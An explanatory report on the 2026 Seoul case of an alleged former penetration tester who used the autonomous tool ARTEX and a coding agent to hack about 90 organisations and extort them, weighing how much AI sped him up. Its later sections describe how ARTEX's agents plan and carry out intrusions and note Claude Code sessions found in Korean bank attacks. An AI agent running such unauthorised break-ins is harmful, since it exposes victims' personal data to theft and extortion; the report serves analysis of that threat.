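# The 2026 South Korean arrests over AI-assisted hacking and data extortion

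## The case in brief and the terms needed to follow it

On 26 October 2026 the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency announced that it had caught seven people suspected of breaking into the computer systems of about 90 South Korean organisations, copying some 8.2 million records and threatening to publish them unless the victims paid. Police count each stolen item of personal data or internal material as one record, so one person may account for several. They accuse the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old they call A, of doing the hacking himself. They say he broke into about 60 of the 90 organisations after he began using generative AI, software that produces text or code on request. The allegations are extortion and breaches of the Network Act, the South Korean law that makes unauthorised intrusion a crime, and no court had tried them at the time of the announcement. Police call this the first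 time they have caught a suspect in the country for large-scale hacking and data theft with generative AI, according to *AI로 개인정보 90곳 해킹…820만건 빼내고 "돈 안 주면 유출" 협박까지* (최, 2026), an article in the business daily Financial News.

That "first" refers to catching someone, not necessarily to the first attack on Korean organisations using AI. A run of break-ins at Korean banks had come to light on 30 September, and officials already believed that AI agents had carried them out (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). A week later the authorities were still trying to identify the bank attackers.

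The main dates, all from the police account, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The alleged thefts begin |
| June 2026 | One victim complains to police, who open an investigation |
| 31 August 2026 | A starts using AI tools |
| 13 October 2026 | Police search A's home in Seoul |
| 15 October 2026 | Police arrest A |
| 23 October 2026 | Police refer A to prosecutors, in detention |
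| 26 October 2026 | Police announce the case |

*南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article, gives the exact start of the AI period as 31 August and its length as 44 days, ending on 13 October. *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026), a report for the technology site ZDNet Korea, states that A began using AI in earnest in late August and continued for a little over 40 days. The search took place on the last of the 44 days, so the police probably ended A's use of AI. Referral, which took place on 23 October, is when Korean police send a suspect and the case file to prosecutors. It is not an indictment, and this one covered only the 15 organisations that had reported a theft.

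By the end of August, the alleged thefts had been going on for almost a year, and detectives had been investigating for more than two months. The scheme was therefore already running before anything the AI tools contributed to it.

### Data extortion and ransomware

Data extortion means stealing data and demanding money for not publishing it. The attacker breaks into a system and copies data the owner would not want made public, such as customer lists, medical details or internal files. The attacker then sends the owner a message, usually with a sample of the data as proof, a price and a deadline.

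In a ransomware attack, the better-known crime, the attacker encrypts the victim's files, so that a hospital cannot open its records or a factory cannot ship its orders, and then sells the key. A victim with good backups can rebuild its systems and refuse to pay. Backups don't help against data extortion, because the thief still has a copy of the data. The victim's systems also keep working, so the threatening email may be the first sign of the theft. A victim who pays gets a promise that the thief will delete the data, but cannot check that it was kept. Many gangs both lock files and threaten to leak them, but neither 최 nor 박 mentions any locked system in the Korean case.

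The group pressed its victims, 최 writes, by warning that exposure would bring a damaged reputation, regulatory fines and lawsuits from the people whose data had leaked. Such threats have force even against a golf club or a private crammer, because it has thousands of members or pupils and legal duties towards them.

Data extortion is also simpler for an attacker than ransomware. A ransomware attacker needs a reliable encryption program, a way to spread it through the victim's network and a working key to hand over at the end. A data thief can stop once the database has been copied out, so the main technical hurdle is the break-in. An attacker who can break in with little effort can target many small victims, which is why it matters so much whether AI made A's break-ins faster.

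People still did the rest of the work, though. A diagram that police gave the press shows A hacking and sending the threatening emails, while accomplices phoned and texted the victims to demand money. Police say the group made demands on 38 organisations, fewer than half of those it had broken into. The arrests may explain part of that gap, but stealing data may also have become quicker than turning it into money.

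### What each tool leaves to the person

Police say A moved from one type of software to another, and the terms for these tools are easy to confuse. All of them can be used in penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A company hires a tester and agrees which systems can be tested. The tester then tries to break in and reports what worked so that the company can fix the weaknesses. Koreans call this "mock hacking", and police say A did this work at a security company from 2019 to 2022.

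A vulnerability scanner is the oldest and simplest of the tools. It sends standard probes to a website or system, compares the responses with a catalogue of known weaknesses, and lists possible matches. Some will be false alarms, and others will be real weaknesses that are useless to an intruder. A person has to tell them apart, work out how to use a promising one to gain access, get in, find the valuable data and take it. 박 writes that A ran this type of tool himself early in the scheme. Nearly everything after the quick initial search is slow, so the number of victims depends largely on one person's skill and time.

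A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code in many steps towards a goal a user sets. The user describes what the program should do; the agent drafts it, runs it, reads the error messages, changes the code and tries again. Most people who use one are building ordinary software. In an attack, a coding agent could write and repair small programs fitted to one particular system, work that takes up much of a human penetration tester's day. The user must still plan the attack, which requires knowing roughly what an intrusion involves, what to ask for next and whether the result is any good, as someone with three years of penetration testing experience would.

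An autonomous penetration-testing tool also does much of the planning. It uses language models to run the whole test: they survey the target, pick a weakness, try it, examine the result and choose the next move. 何 describes it for general readers as a system that automatically performs the simulated break-ins for which companies usually hire experts. Police say A used ARTEX, an open-source tool developed in China. In November the FBI issued an alert about criminal use of ARTEX. *FBI, AI 해킹도구 ARTEX 악용 경보…저장소 내려도 포크·상용판이 계속 돈다* (송, 2026) explains that the user types a goal in everyday language, and AI agents handle the stages from reconnaissance to taking the data out.

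Even then, a person must choose the targets, set up the tool, pay for the language model behind it and decide what to do with whatever it returns. The steps that turn the theft into extortion come later, and a penetration test has no equivalent for them.

A combined ARTEX with a coding agent, according to 박, but 박, 최 and 何 do not name the agent. Others also used ARTEX with a coding agent. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the security company CrowdStrike had found ARTEX and sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic, in the attacks on the banks.

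The mixture makes the central police figure hard to interpret. "About 60 organisations hacked with AI" could mean that A typed 60 targets into ARTEX and left it to run overnight, or that an experienced tester steered 60 break-ins by hand and used a coding agent to save some typing. The two possibilities would show very different things about AI, and the published accounts do not show where between them the case falls.

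### Why the same tools are legal

All of this software is legal to possess. ARTEX was built for companies to check their own security weaknesses, according to 김 and 최 (2026), in *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)*. Automating such checks is useful because skilled testers are scarce and expensive. A typical firm might hire one once a year, though its systems change every week and new weaknesses are found constantly. A small clinic may never hire one. A tool that can run a decent test every night for the price of some computing would help the kinds of organisation on the police's list of victims.

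A security test and a criminal intrusion can look identical in network traffic, since both can use the same probes and exploit the same weakness to gain access. The difference is whether the system's owner gave permission, which software cannot reliably verify. Finding a scanner or a copy of ARTEX on someone's computer therefore proves little by itself. Investigators have to connect the tool to particular unauthorised intrusions.

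### Where the public account comes from

Nearly all published coverage of the case comes from one police briefing. The Financial News published its article online at noon on 26 October. Eight minutes later, 서울신문 published *AI만 있으면 나도 해커” 대기업도 털렸다…“돈 안주면 개인정보 유출” 협박* (2026), which gave the same figures of 90 organisations and 8.2 million records. At about three o'clock, The Korea Times ran an English story by the news agency Yonhap, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Its photograph, like those in the Financial News, came from the police. Neither 최 nor 박 quotes a victim, a defence lawyer or an outside analyst.

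So the agreement among the articles is not independent confirmation, because they all rely on the police account. The police did have good access to the evidence. 최 writes that they arrived at the number of records from forensic examination of digital evidence and from A's own statements. But police also have an interest in presenting a big case, and a suspect may overstate or understate what he did.

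The differences between the articles seem to come from retelling. The Korea Times describes 38 organisations as "suffering losses", but in the Korean articles 38 is the number that received demands for money. It also reports that A learned his skills at the security company, while 최 writes that A taught himself from blogs, and 何 adds YouTube videos.

Several headlines used the phrase "seven arrested", but police were holding only one of the seven, A, and were pursuing cases against the other six without detaining them. The Korean word in the announcement, *geomgeo*, means that police have caught a suspect, whether or not they keep that person in custody. English versions tend to translate it as "arrest". In asiae.co.kr's *Two Ringleaders Apprehended in Thailand, One Extradited and Detained*, about an earlier hacking case from the same police agency, police "arrested" 18 people and sent 11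 of them to prosecutors without detaining them. The articles on the present case disagree about what stage the cases against the six had reached. 박 writes that police had already referred them to prosecutors, 최 that they were still under investigation, and The Korea Times that they faced more questioning.

### What the case could show about AI

Korean headlines immediately presented the case as proof that AI lets anyone hack. The Seoul Shinmun's headline begins, in translation, "With just AI, I'm a hacker too". 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, opens with the claim that "anyone can hack" has become reality. Three weeks earlier, President Lee Jae Myung, speaking about the banks, had already said that AI now lets people without special skills hack easily, as Smalley reported.

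A is an awkward example of that. He had no degree in computing, and 何 reports that he studied arts and sport, but he had spent about three years being paid to break into systems, which prepared him better than most degrees would have. The police made two claims about what his case means. The first is that AI lets one person hit, in a few weeks, a number of organisations that used to take a whole group. The second is that AI lets people carry out such attacks who could not have done so before. The case may turn out to be fair evidence for the first claim, but it is weak evidence for the second because A already knew how to break into systems years earlier.

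The number of records stolen also doesn't show that the hackers needed unusual methods, since ordinary ones can take millions of records from badly defended websites. Asiae.co.kr's *All Members of Criminal Organization Arrested* describes another Korean case, in which police accused a group of hacking 425 websites and taking about 8.5 million pieces of customer information, slightly more than the Seoul total. Police said the sites were vulnerable and that clients ordered the hacks over social media.

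The main question is why A worked so fast and how much of that speed came from AI. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better or faster a person does a task with AI than a similar person does without it. Measuring uplift directly in this case would require watching A work through the same six weeks without the tools, which is impossible. The nearest substitutes are his record before 31 August, the traces that ARTEX has left in other attacks, and experiments in which people try hacking tasks with and without AI. How much the Korean case shows about AI's contribution to crime, and how firmly, depends on whether these three kinds of evidence agree.

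## The police account of the thefts, the threats and the investigation

A small group of companies lost most of the data. 박 reports the police figures for four kinds of victim, and subtracting them from the totals gives a rough figure for everyone else:

| Type of victim | Organisations | Records | Average per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sellers | 3 | 3.22 million | 1.07 million |
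| Funeral-plan companies | 3 | 1.43 million | 477,000 |
| Golf courses | 21 | 1.20 million | 57,000 |
| Private academies | 12 | 0.99 million | 83,000 |
| All others, including hospitals, universities and subsidiaries of large companies | about 51 | about 1.36 million | about 27,000 |
| Total | about 90 | about 8.2 million | about 91,000 |

The 39 organisations in the first four rows together lost 6.84 million records, about 83% of the total. The six insurance sellers and funeral-plan companies lost 57%. Korean funeral-plan companies collect monthly instalments towards a future funeral, often over many years, so even a small one can hold files on many households. One of them lost 1.22 million records, according to 何, which leaves only about 210,000 for the other two.

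Without those six businesses, the police total would have been roughly 3.5 million stolen records, and the number of victims would have barely changed. The total depends heavily on which businesses happened to have weak websites, so the number of break-ins is a better measure of what the hacker achieved. In the earlier Korean case that asiae.co.kr reported, the haul was slightly larger than this ring's but came from 425 websites, or about 20,000 pieces of customer information per site.

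Record counts are also a poor guide to harm. The hospitals are in the row with the lowest average, yet a leaked medical file can do a person far more harm than a leaked golf booking. The data from some academies also reportedly included sensitive information about minors.

Golf courses make up nearly a quarter of the list, which is odd for a campaign that 최 describes as indiscriminate. Police have not published an explanation. The hacker may have sought out golf clubs, or the clubs may have used booking software from the same supplier, so that a weakness found at one could be used against others. If the clubs shared a flaw, the 21 break-ins took much less work than 21 unrelated ones would have, with or without AI.

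### One hacker and six helpers

Police say that only A, the alleged leader of the ring of seven, did any hacking. They say he also sent the threatening emails, and that five accomplices put further pressure on the victims. The accomplices telephoned employees of the hacked organisations and sent threats, according to *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site that draws on the Korean agency Yonhap. The seventh suspect, a person in their twenties whom police call B, gave instructions over Telegram.

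Police call A the head of the ring but also say that B directed the crime over Telegram, so it is unclear how the two divided authority. B may simply have relayed A's orders to the callers. That would have hidden A's identity from the people most likely to be caught, and it would fit with detectives eventually finding him through computer records.

The police describe the use of AI only in the break-ins. A language model could easily have drafted the emails too, but 최, 박 and 何 do not mention this. The phone calls needed people, and the ring had five members for 38 targets.

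### Why the threats could work

The ring threatened its victims with fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. It only had to make the theft known, and other people would do the damage.

A hypothetical example shows why such a threat might work. Suppose a golf club lost 57,000 records, the average for the 21 clubs on the list, and each record belonged to a different member. If one member in a hundred sued and a court awarded each of them 100,000 won, the club would owe 57 million won before legal fees. The ring asked its victims for about 9.5 million won on average, so a manager who believed that paying would keep the theft secret might well pay.

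Paying does not remove any legal duty a company has to report the breach. If the theft comes out later, the company must explain both the leak and the payment. The threat works best on organisations that keep quiet, because a victim that goes straight to the police and warns its customers has already accepted most of the consequences the ring was threatening.

The ring made demands on 38 organisations, but only 15 victims had reported a theft when police announced the case, so at least 23 organisations had received a demand and not come forward. About 52 others received no demand, and some of them may not have reported a theft because they did not know that anyone had copied their data.

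### 360 million won demanded, 300,000 won paid

The demands totalled 360 million won, which The Korea Times converts to $272,000. That averages about $7,200 across 38 organisations. The ring probably demanded more from a large company's subsidiary than from a cram school, but police have published only the total.

박 reports that one organisation paid the ring 300,000 won, or about $230. That is less than a thousandth of the ring's total demands and about 3% of the average demand. The payer may have haggled, sent a first instalment, or been a small business that faced a small demand. The known proceeds of thirteen months would come to about 43,000 won each if split evenly among seven people, and they may not have covered A's bill for the AI tools.

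Police, in 최's account, credit their quick arrests with stopping the ring's takings at 300,000 won. The dates support this for part of the period. Police caught five accomplices in the threats one by one between July and September, and B in early October. A's alleged use of AI, which yielded about 60 break-ins in 44 days, began on 31 August. He was therefore copying data faster than ever while the ring was losing the people who telephoned victims. Even a large amount of data stolen in September would have been hard to turn into money with fewer accomplices.

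The explanation is weaker for the months before July. The thefts began in September 2025, and police caught nobody for about ten months. They received the first complaint in June 2026 but have not said when the ring began making demands. If the ring spent the winter collecting data and sent its first threats in the spring, police had little time to act and can fairly claim to have cut the scheme short, but if the threats began in the autumn of 2025, something other than arrests kept most of the victims from paying.

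The ring may also have been bad at extortion. Professional extortion gangs usually publish some victims' data so that later victims take their threats seriously, but 최 and 박 don't mention the ring doing this. An organisation that ignored the emails may have noticed that nothing happened. The callers also asked for sums so small that they would hardly interest a professional gang.

최 writes that police were still tracing the proceeds and checking whether other organisations had paid without telling anyone. An organisation that paid to keep a theft secret would have a strong reason not to come forward, so the figure of 300,000 won is a minimum.

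On the known figures, though, faster hacking would have earned the ring very little. If it had made demands on all 90 organisations, with one in 38 paying, as actually happened, and each payer meeting the average demand in full, it would have collected about 22 million won ($17,000) for more than a year's work by seven people. The failure of the extortion is only a partial comfort to the people whose records A allegedly copied, since the data had left its owners' control whether or not anyone paid.

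### From one complaint to the arrest

The investigation began with a complaint from one victim in June 2026. Reports of the same method then came in from around the country, and in August the police merged them into a single case. Merging cases lets detectives look for a phone number, email account or network address that recurs across several victims, whereas the threatening email and computer logs from a single golf club may lead nowhere.

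Police had begun arresting the accomplices by August. The most exposed were arrested first, starting with the callers, who had to talk to victims. B, who hid behind Telegram, was not arrested until early October. A was arrested last, although he had allegedly accessed every hacked system.

최 writes that detectives traced A by following the victims' access logs, among other evidence. Servers automatically record when a computer connected, from which network address, and what it requested. Intruders usually connect through other machines, so the address in one log tends to lead to a rented server or somebody else's computer. Logs from many victims are more useful because even a careful intruder may make a mistake in one of the break-ins. Police have not disclosed which trace led to A. The rush of break-ins in September may have helped them, since each new victim provided another set of logs.

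The arrests of the callers disrupted the collection of the money but did not slow the hacking. About two thirds of the break-ins came after police had caught the first accomplice. Catching the people around a hacker used to be a reasonable way to disrupt a ring, but A could carry on because he did not need the callers to get into a system.

On 13 October police searched A's home in Yeoksam-dong, in the Gangnam district of Seoul. They seized the computer, the hacking tools and the accounts that he had allegedly used for the threats. A police photograph in the Financial News shows an officer examining a generative AI program running on the computer, which the caption identifies as the one used in the crimes.

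That running program could be the most informative evidence in the case. Coding agents commonly keep a history of the user's requests and the commands they ran in response. If such histories survive on A's machine, they should show, for each victim, whether he named a target and left the rest to the agent or directed each step himself. Police have published nothing from them, so the public has only the claim that he used AI and a photograph that supports it.

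Police arrested A two days after the search. According to Antipov, he went into formal detention two days after that, on 17 October.

박 reports that police also used AI in the investigation, building a generative AI system for analysis on their internal network. An internal system lets detectives analyse seized files without sending victims' personal data to an outside company. Language models save the most time on bulky, repetitive work, such as sorting logs and documents from 90 organisations. It is not publicly known what the police system did or how far officers checked its results by hand. A defence lawyer may want to know, particularly if any of the published counts came from the system.

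### What the figures rest on

Police have not said how much of the 8.2 million total comes from forensic evidence and how much from A's own statements. Antipov reports that police also seized the stolen data. If they hold the files, they can count the entries without relying on A. They would depend more on his statements to link each file to the organisation it came from, and to identify any thefts of which no copy remains.

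최 describes all 8.2 million records as personal data, while The Korea Times includes internal company records in the total. This difference is another reason not to treat 8.2 million as a count of people.

The most reliable part of the count is the roughly 900,000 records from the 15 organisations that reported a theft, because those organisations can compare the seized files with their own databases. No victim has publicly confirmed the other 7.3 million.

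최 writes that police "believe" AI was used to hack about 60 of the 90 organisations, but does not say how they reached that number. They may have examined the traces of each intrusion, or they may have counted every break-in after A started using the AI tools. The second method would also include any later break-ins he carried out without AI.

A's account of how he learned to hack is even less well supported. 何 attributes the claim that he learned from YouTube videos and blogs to his own statements to investigators. His years at a security company are easier to check, since an employer can confirm them.

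The accounts differ slightly on when the thefts ended. 박 says they ended in the first ten days of October. 최 and 何 say only that they continued into October, and 何 dates the end of the AI period to October 13, the day of the search. Both versions could be right if A's last successful break-in came a few days before the search.

### Where the case stood in late October

The first file police sent to prosecutors covers a sixth of the organisations and about 11% of the records. Under Korean criminal procedure, police have long had ten days from an arrest to hand over a detained suspect or release him, and they made this referral on the ninth day. That deadline is probably why they sent the 15 reported thefts first and kept the other 75 or so for later.

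The largest known losses seem to be missing from the file. The 15 victims in it lost only about 900,000 records together, so the funeral-plan company, which lost 1.22 million, cannot be among them. The three insurance sellers lost more than a million records each on average, so at least one of them must be missing too. Unless the charges leave out part of a victim's loss, these companies had not reported the thefts by the time of the referral.

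The first file may also include few AI-assisted break-ins. Police merged the existing complaints in August, and A's alleged use of AI began on 31 August, so at least some of the 15 thefts came before it. How many came after is not public. A court that tried only this file might therefore hear much more about ordinary hacking than about AI.

The offences A faces include extortion, attempted extortion and breaches of the Network Act. The inclusion of attempted extortion is consistent with the fact that 37 of the 38 organisations are not known to have paid anything.

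Accounts differ on the status of the six others. Antipov and 최 describe them as still under investigation, while only 박 reports a referral. 何 writes that police would continue to pursue the six, which could suggest they were at large, but police had announced that they had caught all seven. Most likely, the investigation of the six was still open on 26 October, though police may have sent some of their files ahead.

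Prosecutors normally have ten days to indict a detained suspect, and a judge can allow them up to ten more. On that timetable, a decision on A was due by about 11 November. The accounts of 26 and 27 October came before that date and do not name any of the victims.

It is also unclear what happened to the data. Antipov writes that police were checking whether any of it had been used for other crimes or had reached the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software and where criminals often trade stolen files. In the case that asiae.co.kr reported, police accused 13 suspects of selling the customer information they had stolen, and this ring had an obvious motive to sell its data because it had earned only 300,000 won from extortion. Seizing A's copy would not recover any data that he or his accomplices had already passed on.

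## Break-ins before and after the AI tools

Police say A, the alleged ringleader, began using two AI tools, ARTEX and a coding agent, on 31 August 2026. Over the thirteen months of alleged thefts there were about 90 break-ins, and police attribute about 60 of them to the period after that date. That leaves about 30 for the previous year, when he ran a vulnerability scanner and did the rest of the work by hand.

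Because both figures are for A, comparing them avoids most of the differences in talent, patience and choice of victims that exist between two hackers. But anything else that changed in his life or methods around the end of August will look like an effect of AI.

### How large the rise was

Police have given only the month of the first theft. If it took place on 1 September 2025, the earlier period lasted 364 days, and A's 30 break-ins averaged one every 12 days. The 60 break-ins in the later 44-day period averaged one every 18 hours, about 16 times the earlier rate.

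Most of these inputs are rounded or uncertain, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Assumption | Before the AI tools | With the AI tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police figures, first theft on 1 September 2025 | 30 in 364 days | 60 in 44 days | 16.5 |
| First theft on 30 September 2025 | 30 in 335 days | 60 in 44 days | 15.2 |
| AI use began on 1 August 2026 | 30 in 334 days | 60 in 74 days | 9.0 |
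| The true split was 25 and 65 | 25 in 364 days | 65 in 44 days | 21.5 |
| 15 of the 60 came before 31 August | 45 in 364 days | 45 in 44 days | 8.3 |
| Nearly all the early break-ins came after 1 March 2026 | 30 in 183 days | 60 in 44 days | 8.3 |
| Police missed 60 early break-ins | 90 in 364 days | 60 in 44 days | 5.5 |

The ratio hardly depends on when the thefts began but is more sensitive to when the AI use began, which 최 dates only to August. If A did most of his early work after 1 March and police also put 15 break-ins in the wrong period, the ratio falls to about 4.

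Missed break-ins can hardly explain the whole increase. A would have needed nearly 500 break-ins in the first year to match his later pace, so police would have had to miss some 470 of them. Chance is not a good explanation either. If the break-ins were independent random events, counts of 30 and 60 would give a 95% range of roughly 11 to 26 for the ratio of his later pace to his earlier one. They were probably not independent, which makes the true range wider, but a rise of several times seems well supported if the police figures are even roughly right.

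### What else could have changed

The slow first year needs explaining as much as the fast autumn does. A averaged one break-in every twelve days, which is slow for someone who used to do this for a living. The simplest explanation is that he was not working at it full time, though police have not said whether he had a job that year. If he went from five hours a week to sixty, for example, the twelvefold rise in hours would account for most of the increase in break-ins, even without the AI tools.

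AI tools could account for some of the extra hours, though. 서 (2026), in *[AI, 보이지 않는 침입자] ③"365일 24시간 빈틈 찾는다"⋯AI가 바꾼 해킹 자동화*, quotes Kim Myung-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, on automated attacks in general. He compares the old hacker to a burglar who had to obtain a key, and the new one to a burglar whose AI circles the house around the clock looking for a gap. If A's tools kept running while he slept, the victims' logs should show activity at all hours, rather than the gaps for meals and sleep that would be expected if he had just worked longer himself.

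Easier targets could also explain the increase. 박 writes that A's targets multiplied indiscriminately once he was using generative AI in earnest, so his choice of victims changed along with his tools. If the 21 golf courses shared a flaw that A found in September, for example, they could be counted as a single discovery. That would leave 40 separate pieces of work in the AI period and lower the ratio from 16.5 to 11. Police have not published which victims fell in which period.

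A newly discovered flaw in a widely used program could have had a similar effect. According to a Microsoft report that 서 cites, companies can take 30 to 60 days to fix a serious weakness exposed to the internet. Any competent intruder who knew of a new flaw would therefore have had about six weeks to exploit it with little difficulty.

AI may have contributed here too. The Korean security company AhnLab warned in late October that autonomous agents scan an organisation's whole outer edge for a neglected weak point and avoid its well-defended core. The Hankyoreh newspaper article *AI 해킹, 일상까지 침범…'쪽문 보안 강화' 시급* (강재구, 2026) gives forgotten temporary files in cloud storage as one example. A weak target should count towards the effect of AI if an agent, rather than A himself, picked it out from many candidates.

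Practice would also have helped A, who had been committing thefts for a year by August. People usually improve gradually, however, and a monthly count of break-ins would show whether he did. If the count rose steadily from one in October 2025 to ten in August 2026, September could simply have continued that rise. A jump to forty in September, after two a month through August, would suggest that the tools made the difference. Police have published only the two totals, which fit either pattern.

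A may also have used information stolen in earlier break-ins. Stolen files often contain passwords, and a password taken from a software supplier in the spring could have opened several of its customers' systems in the autumn. In that case, the logs would show an ordinary login instead of the expected attack on a weakness.

Finally, the early break-ins may be undercounted. Organisations routinely delete old server logs, so evidence of an intrusion from autumn 2025 may have been gone by the time police merged the complaints in August 2026. AI tools tend to keep records of their own work, so A's computer may have held a fuller list of his September victims than of those from the previous winter. If 60 early victims are missing from the count, including them would cut the ratio to 5.5, as the table shows.

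Reported intrusions in South Korea from January to October 2026 were 31.4% above the same months of 2025, according to science ministry figures reported by 서. A's break-ins increased far more, so a general rise in hacking explains very little of that increase.

The alternative explanations don't each need to be large, because their effects multiply. If A doubled his hours, found targets that were twice as easy and became 50% more effective through practice, his rate of break-ins would rise sixfold without AI. AI would then have to account for a further increase of less than threefold. I would call that a large effect on one person's output, but it is much smaller than sixteenfold.

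Police may already have the evidence to separate these explanations. They would need the date, method of entry and hours of activity for each of the 90 victims, as well as A's failed attempts, because successful break-ins could have risen through a higher success rate or just more attempts. Any break-ins he made by hand after 31 August would be especially useful, since they would show how fast he worked without the AI tools in the same weeks.

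Evidence from other cases makes a large effect believable. Unit 42, the threat research team at the American company Palo Alto Networks, examined an attack in which an AI agent took over from a person typing commands. The median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4, 서 reports. This 17-fold drop is close to A's 16.5 only by coincidence, because break-ins do not increase in proportion to the speed of commands. In another Unit 42 case, an attacker with an AI agent got into a company's network in under ten hours, which would have taken a person about two weeks. If two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, the agent was at least eight times faster.

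### Three years as a professional

박, 최 and 유 all describe A as a self-taught hacker with no IT degree. 박 also mentions his three years of penetration testing at a security company, a job he began in 2019 at about 25. Nobody has published what he did between the end of that job in 2022 and the start of the alleged thefts in September 2025.

People learn penetration testing largely by doing it, and in three years someone would learn which of a scanner's warnings are worth pursuing and where companies tend to be careless. Antipov, writing for security professionals, put "former pentester" in his headline and observed that the skills from that job were later useful in the crimes.

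The Seoul police told reporters that large-scale hacking no longer requires a professional hacking organisation and that AI is lowering the "barrier to entry" to cybercrime. According to 최, they reasoned that an individual with AI can now attack many companies in a short time. This reasoning is about how many people a campaign needs and leaves open how much those people have to know.

A had allegedly broken into about 30 organisations before he started using the AI tools, so his record is almost no evidence that AI enables an untrained person to hack. It is decent evidence that AI makes a trained person faster, though the doubts about hours and targets still apply.

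At some of the 60 organisations, AI may still have helped him get past defences that he could not have beaten alone. Police have not described any system that he tried and failed to enter in the spring, then entered with ARTEX in September. Such a case would suggest that AI had improved his ability as well as his speed.

Even the claim about numbers of people needs care. In the earlier Korean case that asiae.co.kr reported, police also caught the 41-year-old head of a security consulting company, whom they accused of hacking about 700 sites. So one professional could reach a very large number of victims without a gang of hackers. A's speed looks unusual, but the article on the older case does not give the time period needed to compare the two men.

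Lim Jong-in, an emeritus professor at Korea University's graduate school of information security, told 강재구 that AI agents now analyse weaknesses and carry out attacks in a person's place, so non-experts can hack widely. He called this the popularisation of hacking. Lim may well be right about the tools, but A is a poor example of a non-expert. The article quotes Lim directly after describing A as a man without an IT degree, and it does not mention the security company.

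강재구 also cautions against blaming the recent run of Korean breaches on AI alone. An emergency inspection by the financial regulator found security shortcomings at 130 of 555 financial firms. In the same article, Hwang Seok-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, calls for AI-based defences but also for basics such as multi-factor authentication and access controls. 최효경 (2026), in *[AI, 보이지 않는 침입자] ① "20년 기업 경영하면서 이런 걱정 처음"⋯기업들 초비상* stays closest to what A's figures support. She uses the Seoul case to illustrate how AI changes the quantity of attacks, and describes AI as adding speed and reach against systems that were already weak.

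The bank attacks may be no better a test of whether untrained people can now hack. *아마추어 해커에게 시중은행들이 털린 이유…AI가 바꾼 해킹 경제학* (박은비 and 윤정민, 2026) describes the person behind them as an amateur and not a master hacker, but investigators had not publicly identified anyone at that point, so there was no work history to check. A was also called an "amateur", but his old job cast doubt on that description.

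A successful theft by a beginner also doesn't prove that AI made the difference. Two middle-school-age boys broke into Seoul's public bicycle service and took the details of more than 4.5 million subscribers, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *Teen Suspects Behind Breach of 4.62 Million Seoul Bike Users’ Data* (2026). 비즈한국's *Ttareungyi* attributes the theft to a flaw in the server's design rather than advanced technique. The boys took more than half as many records as A's ring allegedly did, all from one victim. Targets that weak were already easy to break into, so a convincing case that AI turns beginners into hackers would need a beginner who broke into something better defended.

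### More break-ins, hardly any money

A's pace of break-ins rose about sixteenfold, but the ring's only known income over the thirteen months was one payment of 300,000 won. Something other than the ability to break into systems was evidently limiting its income.

The ring made demands on 38 organisations in all, so at least 22 of its 60 AI-period victims never received a demand. If the ring had already threatened all 30 of its earlier victims, it threatened only eight of the new ones. The arrests of the callers may partly explain why the demands lagged behind the thefts.

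Speeding up only one stage of the extortion has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose the break-in took half of the ring's work on each victim, and sorting the files, writing to the company, telephoning its staff and collecting the money took the other half. Making the break-in 16.5 times faster would then cut the total work by only 47%, so the ring could handle about twice as many victims. A faster break-in also would not make a manager who does not believe the threat, or who decides to call the police, any more likely to pay.

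## Technical reports on ARTEX and the attacks made with it

Police have not published any logs from the computer of A, the ring's alleged leader. But security companies have described logs left by other users of ARTEX, the penetration-testing tool that police say he used. Those accounts show what the tool does in attacks on real organisations.

### How ARTEX works

A user named Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to Faisal's *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (2026). *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes ARTEX's publisher as a Chinese security engineer.

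ARTEX has no language model of its own. Users connect it to an outside one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Its performance therefore depends partly on that model, and can improve without any change to ARTEX itself when a user switches to a better one.

The model picks a step, such as finding out which of the target's systems can be reached from the internet, and ARTEX runs an ordinary security tool to carry it out. The model then reads the tool's output and picks the next step.

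Several agents divide this work. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, a main agent assigns jobs to planners and workers, which record what they learn in a shared graph that maps the target. If one worker finds a password, the others can use it. The agents need some shared memory like this because a long break-in produces far more text than a model can take in at once.

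The security tools are familiar, and Microsoft stressed that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, Faisal writes. ARTEX automates a job that a person used to do, reading one tool's output and deciding what to run next. According to police, A did that work himself for a year with a vulnerability scanner.

The July release date also helps in comparing A's break-ins before and after the AI tools. ARTEX was not public for roughly the first ten months of the alleged thefts, so he could hardly have used it then. His pace of break-ins jumped within two months of its release, a date he did not choose. This makes it a little less likely that the jump merely coincided with the new tool, though a new tool may also have tempted him to work longer hours.

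The tool's GitHub page limits its use to personal learning, code research and local technical checks, and rules out testing live websites or systems. This is narrower than the purpose 김 and 최 gave, which was for companies to check their own security. The Reuters story quotes no other response from the developer. The warning cannot stop anyone who has downloaded the program. Removing the original repository would not stop them either, because copies and commercial versions keep running, as 송 noted when writing about the FBI alert.

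### The break-ins at South Korean banks

Shinhan Bank reported a breach on 30 September 2026. The intruder got in through a service for loan agents, the outside salespeople who bring borrowers to a bank, according to The News International's *South Korea bank data breach* (2026). *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that the breach exposed the data of about 25,000 customers, including their names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. Scammers posing as lenders could use such data, and the Financial Services Commission, a regulator, warned customers on 6 October to watch for phishing and loan scams.

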